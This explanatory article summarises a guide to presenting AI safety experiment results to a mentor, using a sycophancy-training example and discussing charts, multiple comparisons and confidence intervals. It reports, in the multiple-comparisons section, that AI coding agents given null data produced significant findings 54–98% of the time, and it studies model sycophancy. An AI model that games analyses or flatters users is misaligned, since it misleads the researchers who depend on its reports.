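# "Tips On Empirical Research Slides": how to present AI safety results to a mentor

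## The post, its authors and the weekly mentor meeting

Much AI safety research consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher gives a model some text, or trains it further on new data, and measures what it does. Junior researchers often run these experiments under a mentor, a senior researcher they meet about once a week. *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* is a short guide to making slides for that meeting. James Chua, John Hughes, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans published it on 8 January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work.

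Chua and Hughes wrote the text from their own recent experience as junior researchers. At the time, Chua worked under Evans and Hughes under Perez. Both had been mentees in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors. They admit that they were not good at making research slides at first, and the confusing slides they include as warnings are their own. Their advice is for people who do similar experiments on language models.

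The other two authors are Chua and Hughes's mentors. Perez is a research scientist at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and does safety experiments on language models. He has mentored Hughes since the summer of 2023, according to MATS's profile *John Hughes*, and Hughes now works at Anthropic too. Evans directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and lists Chua as a 2024 mentee who has since joined the group. He has mentored more than 30 junior researchers, according to MATS's profile *Owain Evans*. Perez and Evans regularly watch such presentations and put their names to the advice, so the post is good evidence of what they like to see. It is weaker evidence of what other mentors like, and Chua and Hughes argue from their own experience, without data on whether better slides led to better research.

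### A small example experiment

The running example in the post is sycophancy, which Chua and Hughes define as a model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs instead of true responses. Chua had already worked on the problem as a MATS fellow, with Perez among his co-authors. That earlier study, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024), tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. One part of the study is simple enough to put on a slide.

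The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions, using two versions of the prompt (the text a model receives). One version contained the question and a request to reason step by step. The other also contained a remark in which the user suggested that a particular answer, always a wrong one, might be correct. Across 600 questions, the remark raised the rate at which the model chose that wrong answer by 23 percentage points.

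The researchers then applied the intervention, which is the change to the model that the experiment tests. They trained the model on prompts that included such a remark, each paired with reasoning the model had produced without the remark. After this training, the remark raised the rate of wrong answers by only 3 points.

Further training of almost any kind can change how a model behaves, so the fall from 23 to 3 may not be due entirely to the method. To check, the researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same amount of text with no suggestive remarks in it. That copy is the control baseline, a comparison condition that shows whether the intervention itself caused the effect. It scored 16 points, so ordinary extra training accounts for about 7 of the 20 points of improvement, and the suggestive prompts for the other 13. A mentee who showed only the "before" and "after" figures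 would overstate the method's contribution by about half.

During training, Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so the user was sometimes right. If the user had always been wrong, the model might have learned to reject whatever a user proposes, and a low score on the test would have hidden this new fault. A mentor who doesn't know about the random choice can't rule out that fault, and may spend the first five minutes of the meeting on it.

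### MATS and the weekly meeting

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, and the programme calls its participants fellows. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can then apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months. Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS reported in January 2026 that about three quarters of fellows go on to the extension. Many projects therefore run for nine months or longer, long enough for people to forget what a chart from week three showed.

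The time a fellow gets with a mentor depends on the mentor. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week, plus more frequent contact over the messaging service Slack. An hour is also the usual figure in MATS's *Summer 2026*, which describes the programme's streams, groups of fellows and mentors who share a research agenda. Some mentors give more. One adds a two-hour group meeting to the weekly hour, and at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theory, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. In April 2026, a MATS research manager gave the default as 30 minutes. The manager wrote that mentor and fellow discuss only the past week's research and the next week's tasks, while a research manager helps the fellow with everything else, from career plans to conflicts with colleagues.

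Weekly meetings of 30 minutes to an hour add up to 6 to 12 hours with the mentor over 12 weeks, compared with 480 hours of the fellow's own work. Each minute of meeting therefore has to cover 40 to 80 minutes of research, or more when several fellows share the slot.

Chua and Hughes assume that the mentor has several projects and people to manage and needs reminding what each of them is doing. This was plainly true when Hughes took part in the summer of 2023, when the cohort had 60 participants and 15 mentors, or four participants per mentor. The summer 2026 programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which lowered the ratio to 1.2. The premise probably still holds, because many mentors also have research jobs of their own. In the largest stream, which includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research, projects can also have co-mentors as well as a primary mentor.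 Co-mentors come to project meetings as needed, and those who miss some need the reminder more than a mentor who attends them all.

### Perez's norms for meetings

Perez had described his side of the arrangement almost a year earlier, on 29 February 2024, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. Most of that post is about running experiments quickly. Towards the end he lists the default norms for most of the projects he supervises outside Anthropic, which he says he has tailored to junior collaborators.

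He asks them to present results as a slideshow, so that nobody has to wait while someone looks for a result. He also finds slides easier to follow than a purely spoken account or a text-heavy document. He accepts a document of results as the next best option, and adds that the best format probably varies a little between supervisors. That caution is fair, since one mentor in the summer 2026 programme uses the weekly hour to go through the fellow's research log and doesn't mention slides.

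Perez also wants a concrete agenda, with a sense of how long to spend on each point. People tend to linger on whatever comes up first, because there still seems to be plenty of time, and then rush or drop the rest. Alternatively, he suggests putting the most important points first. The agenda should include questions the mentee wants help with, and plots, tables or other concrete results, since supervisors can spot things in a plot that they would miss in a verbal summary. Perez lets the people who run the experiments choose the topics and by default brings no questions of his own, so the meeting may have no agenda if the mentee doesn't bring one.

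Perez also asks mentees for a ranked list of proposed next steps, even when they are unsure what to do. He argues that the others at the meeting find it easier to rank a list than to come up with one, especially since they know the project less well than the mentee does. Elsewhere in the post, he adds that mentees learn to choose experiments by proposing them and hearing them criticised. Both reasons seem sound to me for a short meeting, but a mentor who is busy ranking the listed options may never think of others.

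Perez writes that updates between meetings should include background, because he is involved in many projects and has often forgotten the specifics of the experiment last discussed. One or two missing details can make a result impossible to interpret, and another 12 hours or more may pass before he reads the reply. The random choice of suggested answers in the sycophancy experiment is one such detail.

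### What the 2025 post keeps and what it adds

The two texts overlap heavily, but Chua and Hughes do not say which parts of their advice come from Perez, so the comparison below is based on the texts' wording.

| Matter | Perez, 2024 | Chua and Hughes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A slideshow by default, a document as second best | Slides |
| Background | Full context wherever an update needs it | A first slide that recaps the last meeting |
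| Agenda | A time for each point, or the most important points first | Both: sections in order of priority, each with a time and a number of slides |
| Results | Plots, tables or other concrete results | Large, simple plots, preferably bar charts |
| Next steps | A ranked list of proposals, and questions for the meeting | A list of proposals, a check on priorities, and requests for resources such as computing power |
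| Trends | Logarithmic axes, to reveal regular patterns as models or datasets grow | The same advice, placed among the backup slides |
| The mentor's reactions | Learn to predict what the mentor would say | Try the slides on a friend who has the same mentor |

The last row shows how Chua and Hughes tend to work. Perez recommends that a mentee build a mental model of the mentor, which is hard in the first weeks of a project. In the meantime, a friend who already has such a model can suggest questions the mentor is likely to ask.

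Chua and Hughes's most visible addition to Perez's written description of a good meeting is a set of sample slides for the summary, the agenda and the results. They also show examples of what to avoid: a slide crowded with bar charts, and a heatmap (a grid of coloured cells) that makes the audience search along two axes for one value. The slides may be the most useful part of the post for a reader who has never attended such a meeting.

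They also ask for the prompt beside the plot, shortened if necessary, and for error bars on the results. Perez wants concrete results so that supervisors can notice what the mentee missed. Chua and Hughes extend that reasoning to the evidence behind a result, because the mentee's conclusion might be wrong and the people in the room should be able to criticise the experiment. They could not do so from the figures 23, 16 and 3 alone, without seeing what the user's remark said.

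Perez asks for full context, but he also wants so many results that even an hour feels too short, and his norms don't say how to fit both in. Chua and Hughes propose backup slides, which the mentee keeps at the end of the deck and shows only if a question calls for them. In the sycophancy example, the three bars and a shortened prompt would go on a main slide. The full prompts, the training settings and the random choice of suggested answers could go on backup slides, in case the mentor asks whether the model has simply learned to contradict people.

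"Tips On Empirical Research Slides" recommends keeping one slide deck per project, much as Perez's norms call for one Slack channel per project so that everyone sees the same messages. With a single deck, mentors and collaborators have one link to keep track of, and the mentee can turn back to an old result during the meeting. Chua and Hughes put the newest slides at the front. They leave out most of what Perez says about the rest of the week, including his request for an update after every full day of work.

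On 20 January 2025, Perez and Hughes published a companion post about the work between meetings, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. Hughes wrote most of it. It covers command-line tools, code editors, version control and organising experiments, and it distinguishes quick trials of an idea, which need only a rough code notebook, from longer projects that benefit from more careful engineering. The post came with two shared code repositories. One holds common tools for querying and training models, and the other is a template for new projects with worked examples. The group set them up for MATS mentees of Anthropic researchers, who had often written the same basic code from scratch, and opened both to anyone else.

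## The order of the slides, from summary to next steps

### Summary and agenda

Chua and Hughes open the deck with a summary slide, where the mentee recaps the takeaways from the last meeting, gives this week's outcome and lists what to discuss. A simple plot can go on the right if there is room. A good summary saves time because a mentor who remembers how the mentee built the training data can skip that explanation, and one who has already read the results can ask to talk about something else.

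The outcome is probably the most useful part of the slide because it determines which questions the mentor will ask. If the experiment worked, Chua and Hughes expect the mentor to think about sanity checks, control experiments and extensions to other setups. In a sycophancy project, the mentor might ask whether ordinary extra training would have worked as well, or whether the model still agrees with users who are right. If the experiment didn't work, the mentor will try to find out why, and may suggest better training data or a clearer prompt. A mentor who learns the outcome only on the eighth slide may have spent ten minutes thinking about the wrong problem.

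The split is a little too simple, though. A bug can produce a success as easily as a failure, for instance if the scoring code counts blank answers as resistance to the user. A failure can also mean that the method doesn't work, in which case more debugging wastes time. Quick sanity checks help in both cases, and they are the most common advice in *my most common advice for junior researchers*, a LessWrong post about feedback on research.

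The agenda comes next, with items in order of priority. It includes slide counts and times, so a mentor who wants to ask about a detail can see how much important material is still to come. In a group meeting, the mentees agree beforehand how to divide the time. A commenter on Chua and Hughes's post suggested adding an objective, so that the mentor knows whether the mentee wants to share news, get advice on a specific problem or get broader advice. This seems like an improvement because everyone can tell when the group has met an objective, such as deciding whether to test a larger model, while an item like "new training data, ten minutes" has no natural end.

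### Results, backup slides and next steps

The results come next, with the most important one first. A mentee may have worked hard on ten experimental setups, but Chua and Hughes advise showing the best one, or the one the mentor would find most interesting. Discussing all ten takes too long, and most of them either failed or were replaced by a better setup.

The other nine go on backup slides, along with results that have only just come in and plots the mentee hasn't had time to tidy. Backup slides can be wordier than the main ones. Chua and Hughes suggest several kinds, each of which prepares the mentee for a likely question:

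| Backup slide | Likely question | Example from a sycophancy project |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the measure | What exactly are you measuring? | A question on which the model gave in to the user |
| Full prompts, with arrows or highlighting | What did the model actually read? | The user's wrong reasoning, in a red box |
| Results with more data | Have you tried more data? | Two bars, for 1,000 and 20,000 training examples |
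| Proposed baselines | Could something simpler explain the result? | An instruction in the prompt to ignore the user's opinion |
| Training details | Did something go wrong in training? | Sample training texts, the settings and a curve of the training error |

The definition is especially useful when a new collaborator joins the call. Some baselines belong on the main slides. For example, if a one-line instruction reduces sycophancy as much as the training does, the mentor should see that next to the main result. Baselines that the mentee has thought of but not yet run, or has run and ruled out, fit better in the backup slides.

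*Ten simple rules for effective presentation slides* (Naegle, 2021) similarly recommends that academic talks keep a slide with the details after the conclusions, for use during questions. Naegle also warns that thesis committee members will pursue any detail they see. Mentors may well do the same, which is another reason to keep minor details off the main slides.

The deck ends with the mentee's proposed next steps and any requests for resources. The next steps may be what the mentee most needs to discuss, but because they come last, they are the first to be cut if the results take too long. The mentee can reduce this risk by naming the main decision on the summary slide and reserving time for it in the agenda.

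### The best of ten setups

Showing the best setup first saves time, but it can put a lucky result on the main slide. Suppose none of the ten setups has any real effect, and the mentee tests each at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten find no effect is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one setup appears to have an effect is about 40%.

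That figure includes setups that seem to make the model worse, since a standard two-sided test flags these as often as apparent improvements. A mentee looking only for improvements has about a 22% chance of finding a false one across ten setups (1 − 0.975^10), compared with 2.5% for a single setup.

Real setups are also rarely independent, because they usually share a starting model and test questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied a similar problem, in which a company privately tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score. In their scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the variants' scores moved together. If a mentee's ten setups counted as four independent ones, the 40% chance of a false alarm would fall to about 19%, still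 far above the intended 5%.

Luck can also exaggerate a real effect. Suppose all ten setups leave the model with a true sycophancy rate of 20%, and the mentee measures each on a separate set of 600 questions. The standard error, an estimate of how much a measured rate would vary with new samples, is about 1.6 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

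In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed how this can happen in practice. They submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Anyone who could publish only the higher score would have gained four places by chance. Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

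Chua and Hughes could reply that their mentee hides nothing, since the other nine setups are in the same deck. The rules should also be stricter for a publication than for a weekly meeting. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) proposed that researchers report every experimental condition in their papers, including the failed ones. In its simulations of data with no real effect, a researcher who ran three conditions and could report any two of them, or the trend across all three, got a false positive 12.6% of the time. Adding three other common liberties, such as collecting extra data when the first test fails, raised the rate to 61%.

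The reply is partly fair, but a mentor who sees one good result and doesn't know about the other nine setups has no reason to open the backup slides. The main slide probably won't arouse suspicion either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents assigned different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposing conclusions. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of the methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. A mentor looking at a bar chart is unlikely to spot a problem that expert reviewers usually miss in a full report.

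The mentee should therefore state the number of setups on the main slide, in a short note such as "best of ten setups". Simmons and colleagues recommend including the word "only" in such statements, as in "one of only three conditions", to assure readers that the list is complete.

Seeing the number also helps the mentor judge the result more accurately. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI models, a supervisor tells the first author of a paper to report one significant result and suppress eleven others. The result has a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 3.1% of the time if there were no effect. It passes the 5% test on its own, but it fails under the simplest correction for twelve tests, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by twelve to give a threshold of 0.0042. In twelve independent experiments with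 no real effect, at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower would occur about 31% of the time.

Mentees who use AI coding agents may not know how many setups the agent tried. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four such agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because their choice of which tests to count also depended on the data. To put an accurate count of setups on the slide, a mentee needs a log of every run, including those the agent abandoned.

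The most convincing remedy is to test the chosen setup again on new questions. Because the mentee chose the setup before seeing the new data, the usual 5% false-positive rate applies again. If the experiment is quick to run, this may take less time than arguing about statistical corrections.

### The deck from week to week

The number of setups also grows over the weeks. A mentee who tries ten independent setups a week for five weeks has about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing works. Keeping one deck per project makes the total easier to reconstruct, because the failed attempts stay in the same file as the current best result. Chua and Hughes value the single deck because it gives a consistent account of how the research progressed. However, the newest slides are at the front, so a collaborator who wants the history has to read the deck from the back.

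Chua and Hughes also advise including slides on the paper's current story, meaning its main claim and planned framing. In their experience, people often leave this too late. If the mentee presents the story at weekly meetings and revises it as results come in, the mentor can object before anyone has written a draft. In a sycophancy project, for example, the first version might be that the new training removes sycophancy. If a control baseline then shows that ordinary training also removes some of it, the mentee has to narrow the claim, and the mentor may want a different experiment to support it.

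A mentee who forms a story early may start to favour results that fit it. Simmons and colleagues argue that researchers facing an ambiguous choice tend to convince themselves that the right option is the one that gives a significant result. Keeping old versions of the story in the deck partly guards against this, since the mentor can check whether the claim changed because of new evidence or because the old evidence disappeared.

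### Sentence titles and slides that stand alone

One commenter on Chua and Hughes's post recommended putting sentences or verbs in slide titles, saying that nouns like "Summary" and "Discussion" add little. Naegle gives the same advice and suggests replacing "Results" with the finding, such as "False-positive rates are highly sample specific".

Two classroom experiments offer some support. Alley, Schreiber and colleagues (2006), in *Testing the Effect of Sentence Headlines in Teaching Slides*, compared four sections of a university geoscience course with the same instructor. Two sections saw slides whose titles were mostly short phrases, and two later sections saw slides with full-sentence titles. On 15 exam questions about statements that had moved into the titles, the average score rose from 69% to 79%. Students with sentence titles did significantly better on seven of the questions and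 significantly worse on two.

The largest gains came from slides that originally had no title or a question as a title. The commenter recommends replacing phrases with sentences, and on the ten questions where the slides did this, the average rose from 73% to 80.5%. For facts that stayed in the body text of both versions, the scores were almost identical, at 73% and 74%. The sentence titles therefore seem to have helped students remember the titles and little else. The new titles were also larger and bolder, which may explain part of the gain.

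Garner and Alley, in *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension* (2013), randomly divided 110 engineering students into two groups that heard the same eight-minute recording about magnetic resonance imaging. One group saw slides with phrase titles, mostly with bullet points, and the other saw slides with sentence titles and explanatory images. In an essay written straight afterwards, the sentence-title group averaged 9.39 out of 15 and the phrase-title group 6.73. On a test about a week later, the scores were 7.77 and 5.52 out of 10. The sentence-title group did no better on plain facts.

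These gains are large, but Garner and Alley's sentence-title slides also had about half as many words and more images. Wolfe, Alley and Garner (2012), in *High Quality Visual Evidence on Presentation Slides May Offset the Negative Effects*, tried to isolate the effect of the text by using the same kind of images in both versions. The groups of 52 and 48 students scored 9.8 and 9.2 out of 23.5 on the essay, and the difference was not significant. The images may therefore explain much of the gain in Garner and Alley's experiment, although Wolfe's phrase-title slides also had more animation than earlier ones.

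Unlike these students, mentors know the field, can interrupt, and have to judge a result as well as remember it. But they do have to remember it for about a week, so the title is a good place for the one point they will need at the next meeting. Putting it there makes it more important to check the point first, since a mentor may remember a lucky result just as well as a real one.

Another commenter pointed to management consultants, who make slides that people can understand without a speaker. This would help a co-mentor who missed the meeting, but it could easily crowd the slides. Naegle warns that people can't read full sentences and listen properly at the same time, yet also asks whether someone who heard nothing would still get the slide's main point. A sentence as the title and a well-labelled chart below it should satisfy both demands. The rest of the explanation can go on a backup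 slide.

### An example of a 30-minute meeting

The following example plan uses invented figures. The mentee has trained a model to resist users' wrong suggestions, chosen the best of ten setups, and then tested that setup on 600 new questions. Sycophancy is again the percentage-point rise in wrong answers after a user's wrong suggestion.

| Minutes | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The new training reduced sycophancy from 30 to 12 points | Last week's takeaways, this week's outcome, the decision the mentee needs |
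| 1 | Today we need to choose the next model to test | The objective, then each section with its minutes and number of slides |
| 9 | A third of the improvement comes from ordinary extra training | Bars for 30 (before), 24 (control baseline) and 12 (after), a shortened prompt, and the note "best of ten setups, retested on new questions" |
| 6 | The trained model still agrees with users who are right | Rates of correct answers when the user suggests the correct one, before and after training |
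| 3 | Our paper should claim a gain over ordinary training | The old and new versions of the main claim |
| 9 | We propose testing a larger model before other kinds of bias | Ranked next steps and a request for computing power |

The backup slides contain the other nine setups, the full prompts, the training details and a comparison of 1,000 with 20,000 training examples.

Six slides are few for half an hour, but the mentee might speak for only ten minutes and leave the other twenty for the mentor's questions. Naegle recommends a minute or less per slide, which would allow about 30 slides, but that rule is for talks. If the discussion of the control baseline runs three minutes over, the mentee can postpone the paper's story until next week and still spend the full nine minutes on next steps.

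If sycophancy had fallen only from 30 to 29 points, the first title would be "The new training barely reduced sycophancy", and the third and fourth slides would change too. The mentee would show sample training texts and the training error curve so the mentor could look for a fault. The comparison of 1,000 with 20,000 examples would move from the backup slides to the main slides, because the mentor would almost certainly ask about more data.

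## What a results slide must show: prompt, chart and error bars

A title written as a full sentence helps the mentor remember the conclusion, whether or not it is correct. The prompt and the error bars, which Chua and Hughes call "raw ingredients", let the mentor check it. Their other chart rules mostly save a tired mentor some effort.

### The prompt beside the plot

The prompt goes beside the plot because it shows how the mentee got the numbers. Suppose a chart shows that a model's accuracy falls from 51% to 41% when the user suggests a wrong answer, which looks like sycophancy. If both prompts are on the slide, the mentor may notice that only the one without the suggestion tells the model to reason step by step. The missing instruction could then explain part of the drop, which the mentor could not learn from any statistic calculated from the answers.

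When a mentee shortens the prompt to fit the slide, the safest part to keep is the text that differs between conditions. A commenter on Chua and Hughes's post also recommended showing real model outputs, because people fool themselves less easily when they look at real data. Outputs can reveal faults that the prompt can't, such as scoring code that records the first letter it finds. If the model wrote "B is tempting, but the answer is C", that code would record B.

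### Bars, colours and heatmaps

The axis label should name the measure and state which direction is better. This is especially important in sycophancy projects, because the same deck may include sycophancy charts, where lower is better, and accuracy charts, where higher is better.

Chua and Hughes also print the value on each bar, such as "51.4%" and "41.6%" in their example, so readers don't have to trace bars back to the axis. The decimals can suggest too much precision, though. With 200 questions, each of those rates has a margin of error of about 7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends reporting the number of questions with every score. Chua and Hughes don't list this among their chart rules, but it takes little space, and a mentor can't check the error bars without it.

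The plot should be as large as the slide allows, partly because video calls can blur small text. Chua and Hughes suggest using at most three to five colours on a bar chart, typically for the model before the intervention, the control baseline and the model after the intervention. The commenter disagreed and wrote that more than three bars or colours is fine. The commenter also recommended horizontal bars for some slides. Labels on horizontal bars run in the same direction as the bars, which avoids the diagonal text that makes one of the post's bad examples hard to read.

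A memory experiment gives the limit some support. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021), McColeman, Yang and colleagues showed students a chart with two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second, then asked them to redraw it. They analysed results for 49 students and six formats, including bars, lines and a row of grey squares like a simple heatmap. The number of values affected performance about ten times as much as the format did, and students did worse with eight values than with four in every format.

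A mentor can look at a slide for minutes, so the experiment is better evidence of what people will remember than of what they can read. It also counted values, whereas the post's rule counts colours. Six bars in one colour, showing sycophancy after training on steadily more data, form a single trend, which is easy to remember. Six unrelated training methods are harder to remember, so the stricter limit makes sense for them.

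Classic experiments on reading charts only indirectly support Chua and Hughes's preference for bar charts over heatmaps. In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) asked people to judge by eye what percentage a smaller value was of a larger one. People's average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they had to compare the lengths of segments without a common baseline as when they could compare positions on a shared scale, such as the tops of ordinary bars. Errors on pie charts were about twice those on bar charts.

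Cleveland and McGill hypothesised that shading belongs last in their ranking of ten visual tasks. They didn't test it in either experiment, or include it among the six judgments in their later *An experiment in graphical perception*. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, where they asked 105 people online to estimate the value of single marks that varied in position, length, lightness, colour saturation or another property. People were still more accurate overall with position and length, although the frame around each mark probably helped them more with those two than with colours.

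McColeman and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. With four values, a format had a 50% to 56% chance of producing a smaller error than the next format in the ranking.

The post objects that heatmaps make the reader search along two axes, and none of these experiments tested that. Printing a number in each cell would remove the need to judge shades, but the mentor would still have to find the right cell. The heatmap rule is therefore based mainly on Chua and Hughes's practical argument, which is a good one when the slide is about two or three values. A heatmap is more useful for seeing whether a pattern holds across, say, eight kinds of bias and six models. McColeman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people estimated averages over many values at least as well from colour as from position. A mentee could show the important row as bars and keep the whole grid as a backup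 slide.

Cleveland and McGill also found that people compared two bars less accurately when the bars were farther apart. The control baseline's bar should therefore be next to the trained model's, since the mentor most needs to compare those two.

### The standard error and small samples

Chua and Hughes want error bars so the mentor can tell whether the mentee simply got lucky with ten samples. For a rate such as accuracy, they use the standard error:

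SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the measured rate and N is the number of samples. The 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 SE, because about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The margin, 1.96 SE, halves when the number of samples quadruples. At a rate of 50%, it is 31 percentage points with 10 samples, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

The formula works badly for the case Chua and Hughes mention, a result from ten samples. If a model gets 8 of 10 questions right, the interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. If it gets all 10 right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the error bar has zero length, even though ten questions can't prove the model is perfect.

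The Wilson interval avoids both faults. The simple formula uses the standard error at the measured rate. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated at that possible true rate.

| Correct answers | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
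| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |

The choice of formula matters in safety research, where researchers often hope for a result of zero. If a trained model gives in to the user on 0 of 50 questions, the simple formula produces no error bar. The Wilson interval extends to about 7%, so the model could give in on as many as 1 in 14 questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent samples approximately follow a bell curve. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, for 80,000 sets in total. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count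 how often the intervals contained them.

With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Much of the shortfall probably comes from true rates near 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 2%, for example, 13% of experiments with 100 questions produce no successes, so their intervals have zero width at 0% and miss the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Their Bayesian version starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 8 correct out of 10, it gives an interval of 48% to 94%, almost the same as Wilson. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the mentee's data, did poorly in small samples.

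They admit that the simple formula is usually adequate when its assumptions hold. With 80 of 100 correct, the two methods in the table differ by about a percentage point, so the simple formula is good enough for a quick look at a middling rate. But the Wilson interval takes one line of code in SciPy, a common Python library, so there isn't much reason to use a formula that sometimes fails.

### The error bar on the difference

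A results slide usually compares models, and separate error bars can mislead people about comparisons. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, each with a wrong suggestion from the user. The original model gets 102 right (51%, with an interval of 44% to 58%), and a control model gets 83 right (41.5%, with an interval of 35% to 48%). Because the intervals overlap, many people would conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

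This test is too strict, because the two rates are unlikely to both be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. The commenter who defended extra bars recommended calculating an error bar for the difference between the rates. Cleveland and McGill similarly advised that a graph meant to convey differences should plot them directly.

If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). That gives a difference of 9.5 points, plus or minus 9.7, so the interval just includes zero. But both models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Miller's formula for paired data takes this into account:

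SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation measures how much the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If it is 0.5, the margin falls to 6.9 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 16 points, so chance is no longer a good explanation. In this example, the interval would exclude zero even with a correlation of 0.05.

Pairing helps because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. With a correlation of 0.5, both models are right on about 67 questions and both wrong on about 82. On the other 51, the original model alone is right 35 times and the control model alone 16 times. A fair coin tossed 51 times would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time.

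The mentee can calculate the same margin without the correlation by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new data. However, Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that with very small samples, the paired version of the simple formula also produced intervals that were too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian method for paired data instead.

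Sycophancy is often measured as a difference, even for a single model. If the measure is the rise in wrong answers after the user's remark, each question scores −1, 0 or 1, so the p(1 − p) formula, which assumes scores of 0 or 1, is wrong for that model's bar. The mentee should calculate the standard error from the change on each question.

Miller also shows how to plan an experiment of this size. In one example with 198 questions, the smallest difference a test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once. This falls to 7.5 points if each model answers ten times and the mentee averages the scores for each question. A mentee who hopes for a five-point improvement should probably find more questions before running anything. Miller advises against reducing noise by making the model's answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under study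 and can even increase the variation between questions.

### What the error bar leaves out

Chua and Hughes call their formula a fast heuristic and say it misses the variation across random seeds and prompts. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Two training runs with the same data but different seeds produce different models, and testing one model on thousands of questions doesn't measure how the other would score.

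Suppose a mentee trains three copies of a model with different seeds, and sycophancy falls by 8, 12 and 16 points. The average is 12, with a standard error of 2.3 points across runs. With only three runs, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 2 to 22 points. More test questions would barely narrow it. If a weekly project has room for only three runs, the mentee can draw the three results as dots on the bar to show the mentor the spread.

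Counting prompt variations as new questions can make the error bars too small. If a mentee asks 50 questions in four wordings each and counts every wording, the standard error formula uses N = 200. But if the model always treats the four wordings alike, there are only 50 independent results, and the true standard error is twice what the formula gives.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

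*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small maths model on sets of 100 problems made from templates. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points. When the problems came from 10 templates with 10 versions each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

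To correct this, Qiu multiplied the interval's width by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between versions of the same template. Separate pilot data gave a ρ of 0.74, so ten versions need an interval 2.8 times as wide. The wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. With the same correlation, four wordings per question would need an interval 1.8 times as wide. Resampling whole templates from the test data worked less well. With ten templates, those intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. A mentee with a fixed budget should generally write new questions before rewording old ones.

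The right interval also depends on what the mentee wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

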